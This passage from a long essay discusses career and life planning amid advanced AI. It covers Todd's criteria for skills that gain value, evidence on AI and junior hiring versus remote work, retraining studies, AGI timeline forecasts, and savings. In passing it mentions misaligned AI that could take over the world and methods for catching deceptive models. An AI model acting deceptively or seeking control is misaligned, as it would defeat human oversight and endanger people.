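Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, argues that public pressure in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiations and made him drop his early talk of fighting a nuclear war. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also concluded that the freeze campaign helped get the administration to negotiate. Others point out that Reagan had privately loathed nuclear weapons for years. Some of his admirers think his military build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions, while others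 give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, when the freeze movement was already shrinking.

The protesters' influence is easiest to see in 1982 and 1983, when Reagan had to answer them and Gorbachev wasn't yet in charge, and much harder to trace in the treaty itself. Even if AI campaigners succeed, their influence could also be hard to trace. A future agreement might follow years of protest, a frightening incident and a change of leader, and historians would disagree about which mattered most.

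The freeze also had practical advantages that a campaign to slow AI lacks. Forsberg's proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and satellites could already count many of the missiles. Outsiders would find it much harder to see how fast a company is automating its research. Each side would suspect the other of cheating if it couldn't check, which is why the employees requested the tools for checking before anyone called for the slowdown.

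## Which skills are worth building while AI improves?

People who campaign on AI still have to earn a living, and AI may change what their work is worth long before governments agree on a treaty. People can also see the results of learning a skill more easily than those of any other response to AI. Choosing a skill is hard because knowing that AI can do part of a job isn't enough to predict whether employers will want more or fewer people to do the rest.

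### When AI does part of a job

Suppose an accountant works six hours a day and spends two of them on a task that AI lets her do twice as fast. That task now takes one hour, so she finishes six hours' work in five. Her output per hour rises by 20% rather than doubling, because AI doesn't speed up the other four hours of work.

If her firm has no more customers than before, it needs about 17% fewer hours of accounting. But competitors have the same software and may force the firm to cut its prices in proportion, which would bring in more business. The increase depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Sales grow by a factor of 1.2^*e*, and each hour of work now produces 1.2 times as much, so the firm needs 1.2^(*e*−1) times as many hours as before.

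With *e* = 0.5, employment falls by about 9%. With *e* = 1, the two effects cancel out, and with *e* = 2, employment rises by 20%. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Benjamin Todd (2025) gives examples of demand that responds weakly and strongly to price. He files one tax return a year and wouldn't file two if the price halved, whereas people took many more taxis once Uber made them cheaper and more convenient.

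| What AI does | Output per hour | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the speed of a third of the job | 1.2 times | Down 9% | Up 20% |
| Does a third of the job in no time | 1.5 times | Down 18% | Up 50% |
| Does nine-tenths of the job in no time | 10 times | Down 68% | Up tenfold |

The bottom right-hand figure is hard to believe because it requires customers to buy a hundred times as much when the price falls by 90%. They might do that with software, but not with dental check-ups. As something gets cheaper, people usually run out of uses for more of it and *e* falls, so employment in an occupation may grow at first and shrink later. Todd notes that this happened in British textile manufacturing, where employment grew greatly with mechanisation and then declined several generations later. If AI does the whole job, no human hours are needed, whatever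 the elasticity.

The formula leaves out a lot, including that wages are only part of a firm's costs and that a firm with few competitors may keep prices high and staff numbers low. It still explains why two people whose work AI speeds up equally can have opposite prospects.

### Radiologists and bank tellers

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the standard example of workers whom AI was supposed to replace. Todd told Qureshi that they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI might make them 20% or 30% more productive, much as in the accountant's case. They also talk to patients and colleagues, deal with broken machines, and decide which scans to trust. The profession has survived. Todd said that the number of radiologists in the United States had risen and that their average pay was something like $500,000, though he gave these figures loosely.

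We can't tell from this whether AI helped radiologists or just didn't hurt them, because an ageing population needs more scans anyway and the law limits who may sign off a diagnosis.

Bank tellers are the other favourite example. Cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, and the number of tellers in a typical branch fell from 21 to 13. (Todd said in the interview that staffing halved, but this is a 38% fall.) Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Teller employment peaked in 2008 and then fell, which Todd attributes to online banking.

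At 13 tellers per branch, banks needed 62% more branches to employ the same number of tellers. Cheaper branches were probably not the only reason they opened so many, since Congress made it much easier in 1994 for banks to operate across state lines. Teller employment peaked in 2008, during a financial crisis, so online banking may not be the only cause of the decline that followed. Tellers show that an occupation can grow for 20 years after a machine takes over its best-known task, but they are weaker evidence that the machine caused the growth.

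Twenty years of growth in teller jobs is long enough to matter to someone choosing a career. A person who became a teller in 1988 could have worked through all of it, while someone who started in 2008 joined just as it ended.

### Todd's criteria

Todd recommends thinking about skills rather than job titles, and told Qureshi that four kinds should gain value as automation spreads.

Some skills are hard for AI to automate fully. Developers train AI mostly on text and images from the internet, then improve it through trial and error on problems with answers a computer can check. This works well for mathematics and programming, but less well for building a company, where success takes years to judge. It also works badly for physical work such as repairing a boiler, because the internet has very little data on how to move one's hands.

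Other skills complement AI, meaning they become more useful as it improves. An engineer who reviews AI-written code has more to review each year. Todd also favours skills that produce things people would buy far more of, such as healthcare, and skills that are valued partly because a human does the work, such as caring for older people.

In his 2025 article, he treated the wish for a human touch as one reason a job might be hard to automate. His fourth criterion was that a skill should be hard for other people to learn. This older criterion is worth keeping because if a skill takes only a month to learn, a rise in pay will soon attract enough newcomers to bring it back down.

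The table applies all five criteria to some kinds of work, most of which Todd discusses. The ratings are rough.

| Work | Hard to automate | Complements AI | Demand can grow a lot | Customers want a person | Slow to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewing AI-written code | For now | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making bespoke suits | Yes | No | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
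| Serving in an expensive restaurant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preparing simple tax returns | No | No | No | Rarely | No |

Todd expects the tailor's pay to rise as fast as other incomes but no faster, because better AI doesn't make a handmade suit more useful. He expects much the same for the waiter, because too many other people could do the job.

The "hard to automate" column is the least reliable because it goes out of date so quickly. In June 2025, Todd wrote that AI could only do software tasks that take people about an hour. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at a 50% success rate. Todd had warned that progress might be this fast, but any list of safe skills is still worth checking against what the newest models can do, preferably by giving one of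 them a real piece of work.

Todd's first recommendation is to learn to use AI to solve real problems. Employers seem to agree. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which 35% of entry-level job advertisements required AI skills. By Todd's criteria, however, the basic version of this skill shouldn't raise anybody's pay for long, since a graduate and all her competitors can learn it in a few weeks. It may get her an interview, but to earn more than the others, she also has to know a field well enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

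He is less sure about programming, which 80,000 Hours used to recommend. He thinks a month or two of learning to code may be worth more now, because AI helps beginners learn faster and do more with what they know. Years of study may be worth less. He is also unsure about routine writing, administration, translation, animation and driving. Management and knowing how to get things done in government do well on his criteria, and safety organisations also want people with both.

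### The consultant and the plumber

Robots still can't do a plumber's work, since every house is different and the pipes are behind the wall, so people sometimes conclude that students should learn a trade. Todd nevertheless told Qureshi that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because white-collar jobs pay so much more today. White-collar pay could fall and plumbers' pay could rise for a long time before the two were equal.

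Suppose, using invented numbers, that a consultant's pay starts at $100,000 and falls by 5% a year, while a plumber's starts at $60,000 and rises by 5% a year. The plumber would earn more each year from the seventh year onwards, but would overtake the consultant in total earnings only in the twelfth year, or later if the plumber began with a poorly paid apprenticeship.

Plumbing also does worse on the other criteria than its reputation suggests. It is hard to automate and fairly slow to learn, but most households don't want much more plumbing than they have, and better AI doesn't make a plumber much more useful. If many office workers retrained as plumbers, they would bring down plumbers' pay.

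But Todd's argument assumes that the student can get the consulting job. Consultants' pay could hold up even if firms stopped hiring new ones, and a high average salary wouldn't help a student who couldn't get hired. Junior consultants do research, analyse data and draft slides, all of which AI does well. Todd accepts that the outlook for entry-level office jobs may be poor. He suggests that graduates look for work that is messier, more social or closer to management, and he favours small, growing organisations, where juniors get responsibility sooner.

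He thinks the case for learning a trade is stronger than it used to be for a student who was already undecided between a trade and college. That seems right, and it applies to many people. A weak student who has debts and is good with their hands wouldn't be giving up a job at McKinsey to become a plumber.

### Whether AI is already keeping young people out of work

The most influential evidence on entry-level jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper divided occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, or roughly how much of the work a language model could speed up.

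From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

Nearly half of the 19% gap is growth in other occupations, and total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the gap doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also didn't find widespread job losses across the economy.

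Two patterns in the data point to AI as a cause of the employment gap for young workers. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, so the occupations themselves weren't collapsing. The employment declines were also concentrated where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to help them work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, gained through practice and from mentors.

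### The case for blaming remote work

The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that looks only at AI could therefore attribute effects of remote work to AI.

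Remote work could easily hurt beginners. A firm that hires a junior is partly investing in the experienced worker that person will become. Working from home makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so the investment returns less. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which engineers who sat near their coworkers received 18.3% more feedback and their code improved. The gains were largest for young and newly hired engineers.

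Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predicted about the same fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that by 2025 the share of new financial analysts hired at junior rather than senior level had fallen by about 5 percentage points relative to carpenters.

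Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote-friendly occupations, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that also pointed to remote work.

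The economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, which would mean AI didn't start the decline. Lambert and Schindler date the break to late 2022, almost exactly when ChatGPT was released, so the timing is weaker evidence than Deming suggests. But few firms could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release, which supports his view.

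### How far the two sides really disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanation on their own data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What they adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
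| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three together | 8 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, but education explains about half. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates at the same time. Or AI may have hurt graduates in particular, because it is best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides a real effect. After all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to an advantage of 3 points for the exposed jobs, so the adjusted data are compatible with both no effect and one as large as the original figure.

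The two teams also measured different things. One counted young people in work, while the other measured juniors' share of new hires, using data that ended in 2025. Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out strong effects of AI on jobs.

Freelance postings in writing and programming fell by about 21% between 2023 and 2025, according to a study cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Remote work can't easily explain this drop, because online freelancers already worked from home and their clients weren't training them for promotion. In a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker used government records rather than ADP's and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries and states most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Remote work could still explain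 this decline, but the government records make it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of ADP's customers.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews research from several countries. A German study found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment once it controlled for remote work and the recession. A study of 110 economies found that job ads fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

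Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other people. There could still be a gap in exposed occupations, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café isn't unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 that put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6% and their underemployment, meaning work that doesn't usually need a degree, at 42%. Many graduates were underemployed long before ChatGPT, so the 42% figure doesn't measure AI's effect either.

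The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, so a generally weak job market must explain part of the rise among graduates. In spring 2026, employers told the National Association of Colleges and Employers that they planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates. The previous autumn, they had expected to hire 2.4% fewer.

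AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody knows by how much, and it hasn't kept graduates in general from finding work. Remote work may be another cause, and *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that the two may be connected. Remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks that people could share online, which made the routine ones easier to automate.

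A young person doesn't need to know who is right, because working in an office beside experienced colleagues protects against both dangers. It provides the supervision that remote workers miss and the tacit knowledge that AI lacks. Such a job might be worth a somewhat lower salary.

### What managers would give to AI

An experiment by Rost and Stephany is more informative about which skills to learn. In the summer of 2026, they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity for work that entry-level staff usually do. A randomly chosen half of the managers read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. The rest read about tasks that need judgement, such as interpreting information or preparing recommendations for individual customers.

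The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring somebody. The average was 3.2 for the standardised tasks and about half a point lower for the complex ones. They wanted a person to check AI's work in both cases, but thought this was slightly more important for complex tasks.

The managers were randomly assigned which description to read, so the tasks must have caused the difference in their answers. But they were answering about an imaginary vacancy, and only about one in eight of the firms the researchers contacted took part. The half-point difference also means that a junior who does complex work is only modestly safer than one who does routine work, and plenty of managers would still consider the machine.

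Experience didn't fully protect people either. Among managers, 31% expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years, and 25% expected the same for experienced staff. Most expected no change for either group.

Rost and Stephany also cite research by Westby and colleagues, which found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared. Employers also asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior vacancies that remained. Beginners must now arrive with some of the skills they used to learn at work. One way to gain them is to run a small project from start to finish, such as a local sports league's bookings or a charity's website, for people who will complain if it goes wrong.

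### Whether fear makes people train

Earlier evidence on smoking and climate change left it unclear whether worry makes people act. Fear of losing a job to a machine seems more likely to do so, because a worker can respond by learning a skill.

Innocenti and Golin surveyed workers in 16 countries and found that those who felt more threatened by automation were more likely to say they intended to train outside their workplace. This correlation doesn't show that feeling threatened leads people to train, since ambitious people may both follow technology news and sign up for courses. The finding also covers only intentions, and finishing a course is much harder than intending to take one.

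In an experiment in Germany, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner told a random group of workers how easily machines could do the work in their occupation. Most workers had underestimated the risk, especially those in the most automatable jobs. The information made workers more concerned about their future at work and more willing to train. Among those in highly automatable jobs, willingness to train rose by about five percentage points, which substantially narrowed the gap between them and people in safer jobs.

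That is a real effect for a few sentences of information, though most people did not change their minds. As with the frightening health messages, we can't tell whether distress contributed to the effect or the new information was enough on its own.

In a Danish experiment, Humlum and Vestergaard told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them in their own tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they went on to use it. Many said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training first. Fear might have worked better than the promise of saved time, but frightened employees would face the same restrictions.

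Someone who is worried about automation and wants to respond by building a skill should start with a small step and set a date for it. Todd suggests finding one new use for AI at work this week and choosing one skill to improve this month. Employers may achieve more by giving staff two hours on a Friday to try AI tools than by warning them about redundancy.

### Whether the training pays

Most studies of retraining are about people who lost jobs before generative AI existed. In one of the more relevant studies, published by the New York Fed in 2025, Hyman, Lahey, Ni and Pilossoph examined 1.6 million stints in American public job programmes between 2012 and 2023. They compared people who trained with similar people who only got help looking for work.

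Workers from occupations exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than other workers did. Those who trained for jobs that involve a lot of AI gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. Most of these people had held low-paid jobs, so the results may not apply to engineers, for example. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and people who choose training may be more determined than those who don't.

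Randomised trials give better evidence about particular programmes. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of American schemes that work with hiring employers to train low-paid workers for a specific industry, such as computing or healthcare. Participants' earnings rose by roughly an eighth to a third. The schemes screened applicants first, so these gains apply to people the organisers expected to succeed. A course without an employer involved may raise earnings much less. Before paying for one, it makes sense to ask which firms hired last year's students.

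### If AI can do nearly all work

Everything so far assumes that AI will leave people work to do. If AGI arrives and robots follow, a skill might lose its value within a few years of someone learning it. A student who spends three years qualifying as an accountant or a plumber could then find that the training is soon of little use.

Some economists reply that wages could keep rising as long as machines can't do quite everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a product takes 100 different one-hour tasks, none of which can be skipped. If AI does 50 of them at almost no cost, each product needs only 50 hours of human work, so a worker can produce twice as much. If AI does 90, the worker can produce ten times as much, and if it does 99, a hundred times as much. Human time is then the only scarce input, so employers compete for it and wages rise enormously.

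All of this reverses when AI can do the last task. If a machine can do an hour of that work for a dollar, no employer will pay a person much more than a dollar for it. Going from 99% of tasks automated to 100% affects pay more than all the automation before it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends and their economic effects, built a detailed model called GATE. As Todd describes it, wages rise about tenfold by 2037 under the default assumptions, then collapse as AI takes over the last tasks that need people. If 1% of tasks always need a person, wages rise indefinitely. The 2037 date follows from the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

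The last 1% of tasks might not keep everyone employed, because they would have to provide work for the entire labour force, including people who are bad at them. If the remaining tasks were making art and comforting the dying, some people would be very well paid and many would have nothing to offer. Todd admits that not everyone can be an artist.

Customers may also refuse to pay for the human part. The example assumed that nobody can skip a task, but people often skip human work when the alternative is cheap. Todd points out that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding but play a recording instead. The more expensive the human part becomes, the more reason a business has to offer a version without it. Even a legal requirement to use a human might not last. If an AI judge were faster, nearly free and demonstrably fairer, voters might eventually object to waiting two years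 for a human one.

However, some people will prefer a human simply for being human. Todd told Qureshi that the economist Alex Imas argues "relational jobs", such as caring, luxury services and art, could expand greatly as everything else gets cheaper. A rich society might employ far more nurses, coaches and musicians than ours does, but no one knows how many more because no society has yet been in that position.

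The model also describes average wages, which can rise while many workers suffer. Epoch has estimated that about a third of work tasks can be done remotely, and that automating all of them would make the economy two to ten times larger. Todd expects pay for the remaining tasks to rise by a similar factor. But the people who used to do the remote tasks would need other work, and if they all moved into the remaining tasks, the number of people competing for that work would grow by half. Retraining would also take time, for example for a 50-year-old translator becoming an electrician.

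Todd thinks people should take the same next step whether or not full automation is coming, because partial automation has to come first and skills will pay well during that period. This is a good argument for skills that are quick to learn or that pay during training. It is a much weaker argument for a qualification that takes eight years. How long to study depends on when a person expects AGI.

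He also mentions saving more. If wages collapsed, people would depend on what they owned and what governments gave them, neither of which depends much on skill. For somebody in a secure job, an expensive master's degree might therefore be a worse preparation than putting the same money in a broad investment fund, although shares might lose their value too. Savings would also help if AI disappoints and the person loses their job in an ordinary recession.

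Some skills don't depend on a labour market. A person who learns to cook, speak Portuguese or look after a sick parent will still be able to do those things if nobody pays for them, and will probably have more time for them.

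## How should a person plan when forecasts differ by decades?

Nobody knows whether someone who qualifies in a profession today will be able to use the training for two years or twenty. Forecasters put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of this century, and many admit they could be wrong by decades.

### What the forecasters expect

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI good enough that the company that had it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland gave the same chance by mid-2030.

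In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and explained a simple way to reach them. They start with how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers were twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over a normal speed of 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programming 20 times as fast as without AI, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in May 2028.

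The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up work, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees thought in April that AI made them about four times as fast, which would bring the automated coder forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 puts the automated coder in spring 2030. The project also assumes that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a pause or a strict new law would make its dates too early.

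In November, many forecasts for advanced AI moved to earlier dates. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication to protect its secrets, so outsiders can't tell how convincing it is. Kokotajlo now expects that 2027 will bring an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz gave a little under a 50% chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and worried that some people were overreacting.

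Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast even more. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). He also admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

In late July, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032 on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. To count, a system must do several things, including directing a robot to assemble a model car. The median was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has easier criteria that don't involve a robot.

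The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts expects a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. The panel's demanding definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its typical expert is underestimating progress.

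In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress.

| Who, in 2026 | What they forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
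| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Ord, July | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring | AI better than leading professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
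| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A company could have an automated coder years before anyone has an AI that outperforms good lawyers, teachers and managers. Ord told Rob Wiblin (2026) that even a superintelligent AI might begin like a brilliant new graduate, and might need six months to 20 years of experience to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. A programmer should therefore pay more attention to the first rows of the table than a hospital manager should.

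### Planning for a range of dates

Ord thinks people go wrong when they reduce a forecast to a single year, and he uses Kokotajlo's as an example. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own range is wider, with a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years and a 10% chance that it will take more than a century.

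After Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, he moved his forecasts later, then earlier again in 2026. A student who switched degrees after each change could have trouble finishing one.

A politician shouldn't treat uncertainty about timing as permission to assume whatever is convenient. Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect one in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, because there would be no time for anything better. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava from a later eruption.

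Todd describes three scenarios for the future of AI. In the first, staff at the leading companies are right, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of chips and other bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working well, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

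He told 80,000 Hours that people should weigh these scenarios differently depending on how much more useful they could become. A student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI arrives in the first scenario, so she can do little about it. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. The student may therefore do more good by preparing for the second scenario, although AGI might arrive before she is ready. The official, who already has influence and would gain less from further preparation, can concentrate on the first.

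This reasoning also suggests when to stop preparing. Suppose another year of preparation would make someone 40% more useful, but help will be worth 20% less by then because more people will be working on the problem. The extra year is worthwhile, since their help would be worth 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 times what it is now. If the year would make them only 20% more useful, starting now is better, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The chance that AGI arrives during that year is a further reason to start now.

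### Whether to train first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman can either start safety work now and produce one unit of useful work a year, or train for two years and then produce two units a year. Her work counts only until AGI arrives. If that takes *T* years, starting now yields *T* units and training first yields 2(*T* − 2). These are equal when *T* is 4, so training first is better if AGI is more than four years away.

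She doesn't know when it will arrive, so she gives three dates a probability each.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Units if she starts now | Units if she trains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 3 | 2 |
| 8 years | 35% | 8 | 12 |
| 20 years | 40% | 20 | 36 |
| Expected total | | 11.55 | 19.1 |

Training is the much better choice, although she has a one in four chance of regretting it. She loses one unit if AGI comes in three years but gains 16 if it comes in 20.

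Starting now comes out ahead only if work in the three-year case counts more than about 31 times as much as work in the other cases. If *w* is the weight on that work, starting now yields 0.75*w* + 10.8 and training yields 0.5*w* + 18.6, and these are equal when *w* is 31.2. If AGI might come in two years instead of three, the threshold falls to about 16, because she would still be training when it arrived.

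The example is biased towards training because it assumes that a person who starts now never gets better, whereas most people learn at work. If she would reach two units a year after four years in the job, starting now would produce just as much as training when AGI takes longer than four years, and more when it comes sooner. Training first therefore makes sense mainly if nobody will hire her without it, or if it teaches something she would learn much more slowly at work. A medical degree qualifies, but a second master's degree in her own field probably doesn't.

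### Why early work might count for more

Early work can come out ahead even without a weight as high as 31 if the value of a year's work falls steadily over time. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, training is only slightly ahead, by 4.5 units to 4.0, and if it is worth 25% less, starting now is slightly ahead.

Falls of about this size are plausible. The AI safety workforce was growing by 21% to 30% a year, according to the 2025 count. If an extra worker's effect is inversely proportional to the number already there, as in the earlier example, the value of each worker's contribution falls by 17% to 23% a year. At those rates training is still the better choice, but by so little that she should decide based on her other circumstances.

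Other reasons also favour early work. If AGI comes soon, governments and companies will have had less time to prepare, so a good safety test or a draft law may make more difference. People preparing for early AGI can also see which models and companies they are dealing with, whereas someone preparing for 2040 has to guess. One reader, replying to Ord in the *Broad Timelines* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if it comes soon. For example, a method for catching deceptive models in 2027 might still help in 2035, but a doctoral thesis due in 2031 would be too late if AGI arrived in 2027.

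Ord agrees that early work has these advantages, but he thinks people who already work on AI safety may overrate them. Some projects need years to grow before they have much effect. In 2009 he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord once decided against writing another book because AGI seemed too close, but he now thinks that was a mistake. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees only a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

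He acknowledges that his example leaves out the falling value of work. He guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time, all things considered. He wants some people to prepare for AGI next year and others to prepare for AGI after 2040.

### The case for a normal life

C. S. Lewis answered a similar question in "On Living in an Atomic Age", a 1948 essay. When people asked how they should live now that an atomic bomb might kill them, Lewis replied that they should live as their ancestors had lived with plague and Viking raids. Even without the bomb, everyone was going to die, and many would die painfully. If a bomb was coming, he wanted people to be working, reading, bathing their children and talking to friends over a pint when it arrived, rather than huddling together in fear.

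Lewis's reply helps with the fear of one's own death, which was always coming, but less with the fear of human extinction, because a villager who died of plague could hope that other people would live on. He was also writing mostly for people who could do nothing about the bomb. A physicist or a diplomat could have accepted his advice about the pint and still had to decide what to do about the bomb in their work.

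Mowshowitz made a more practical argument in 2023. He thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone if people build AGI soon, but he advises almost everybody to keep preparing for an ordinary future, because it might happen. He also argues that people who live as if the world were about to end enjoy it for a week or a month, perhaps a year, and then have to live with the consequences. They lose touch with friends who have made other plans. If they have taken on large debts or abandoned a career, they may also find it harder to admit that they were wrong about AI.

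He accepts some changes, such as doing the most important things on a bucket list sooner. But he thinks it is hard to gain much extra happiness now by ruining an ordinary future. Someone who spends a retirement fund in two years won't enjoy those years ten times as much.

By November 2026 Mowshowitz considered superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility. He warned against plans that need more time than that, but also against plans with no fallback if AI takes longer.

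### Pensions and debt

Mowshowitz would keep saving, though not always as much as in a world without AI. Assets might be useful in many futures besides an ordinary retirement, and American savers can usually withdraw from their pensions early by paying income tax and a 10% penalty. He stresses that his answers about money aren't investment advice, and the other views here are opinions too.

An employer's contribution can outweigh that penalty immediately. A worker who pays 25% income tax keeps 75 cents of a dollar of salary. If she puts that dollar into her pension instead and her employer adds another, she can withdraw both early and keep $1.30 after tax and the penalty, although she may have to leave the job first.

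A simple model shows how much less a person should save if she might never need the money. Suppose she would save 15% of her income for old age if she were sure to need the money, and a 10% rise in spending does her equal good whether she is rich or poor. She should then save *kp*/(1 + *kp*) of her income, where *p* is the probability that the savings will be useful and *k*, here 0.176, is how much old age matters to her compared with the present.

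Someone who would otherwise save 15% of her income for retirement should save about 10% if she sees a 40% chance that the money will be useless, either because she will be dead or because AI will have made everyone rich. At an 80% chance, she should still save about 3%, and she should stop only if she is nearly certain the money will be useless.

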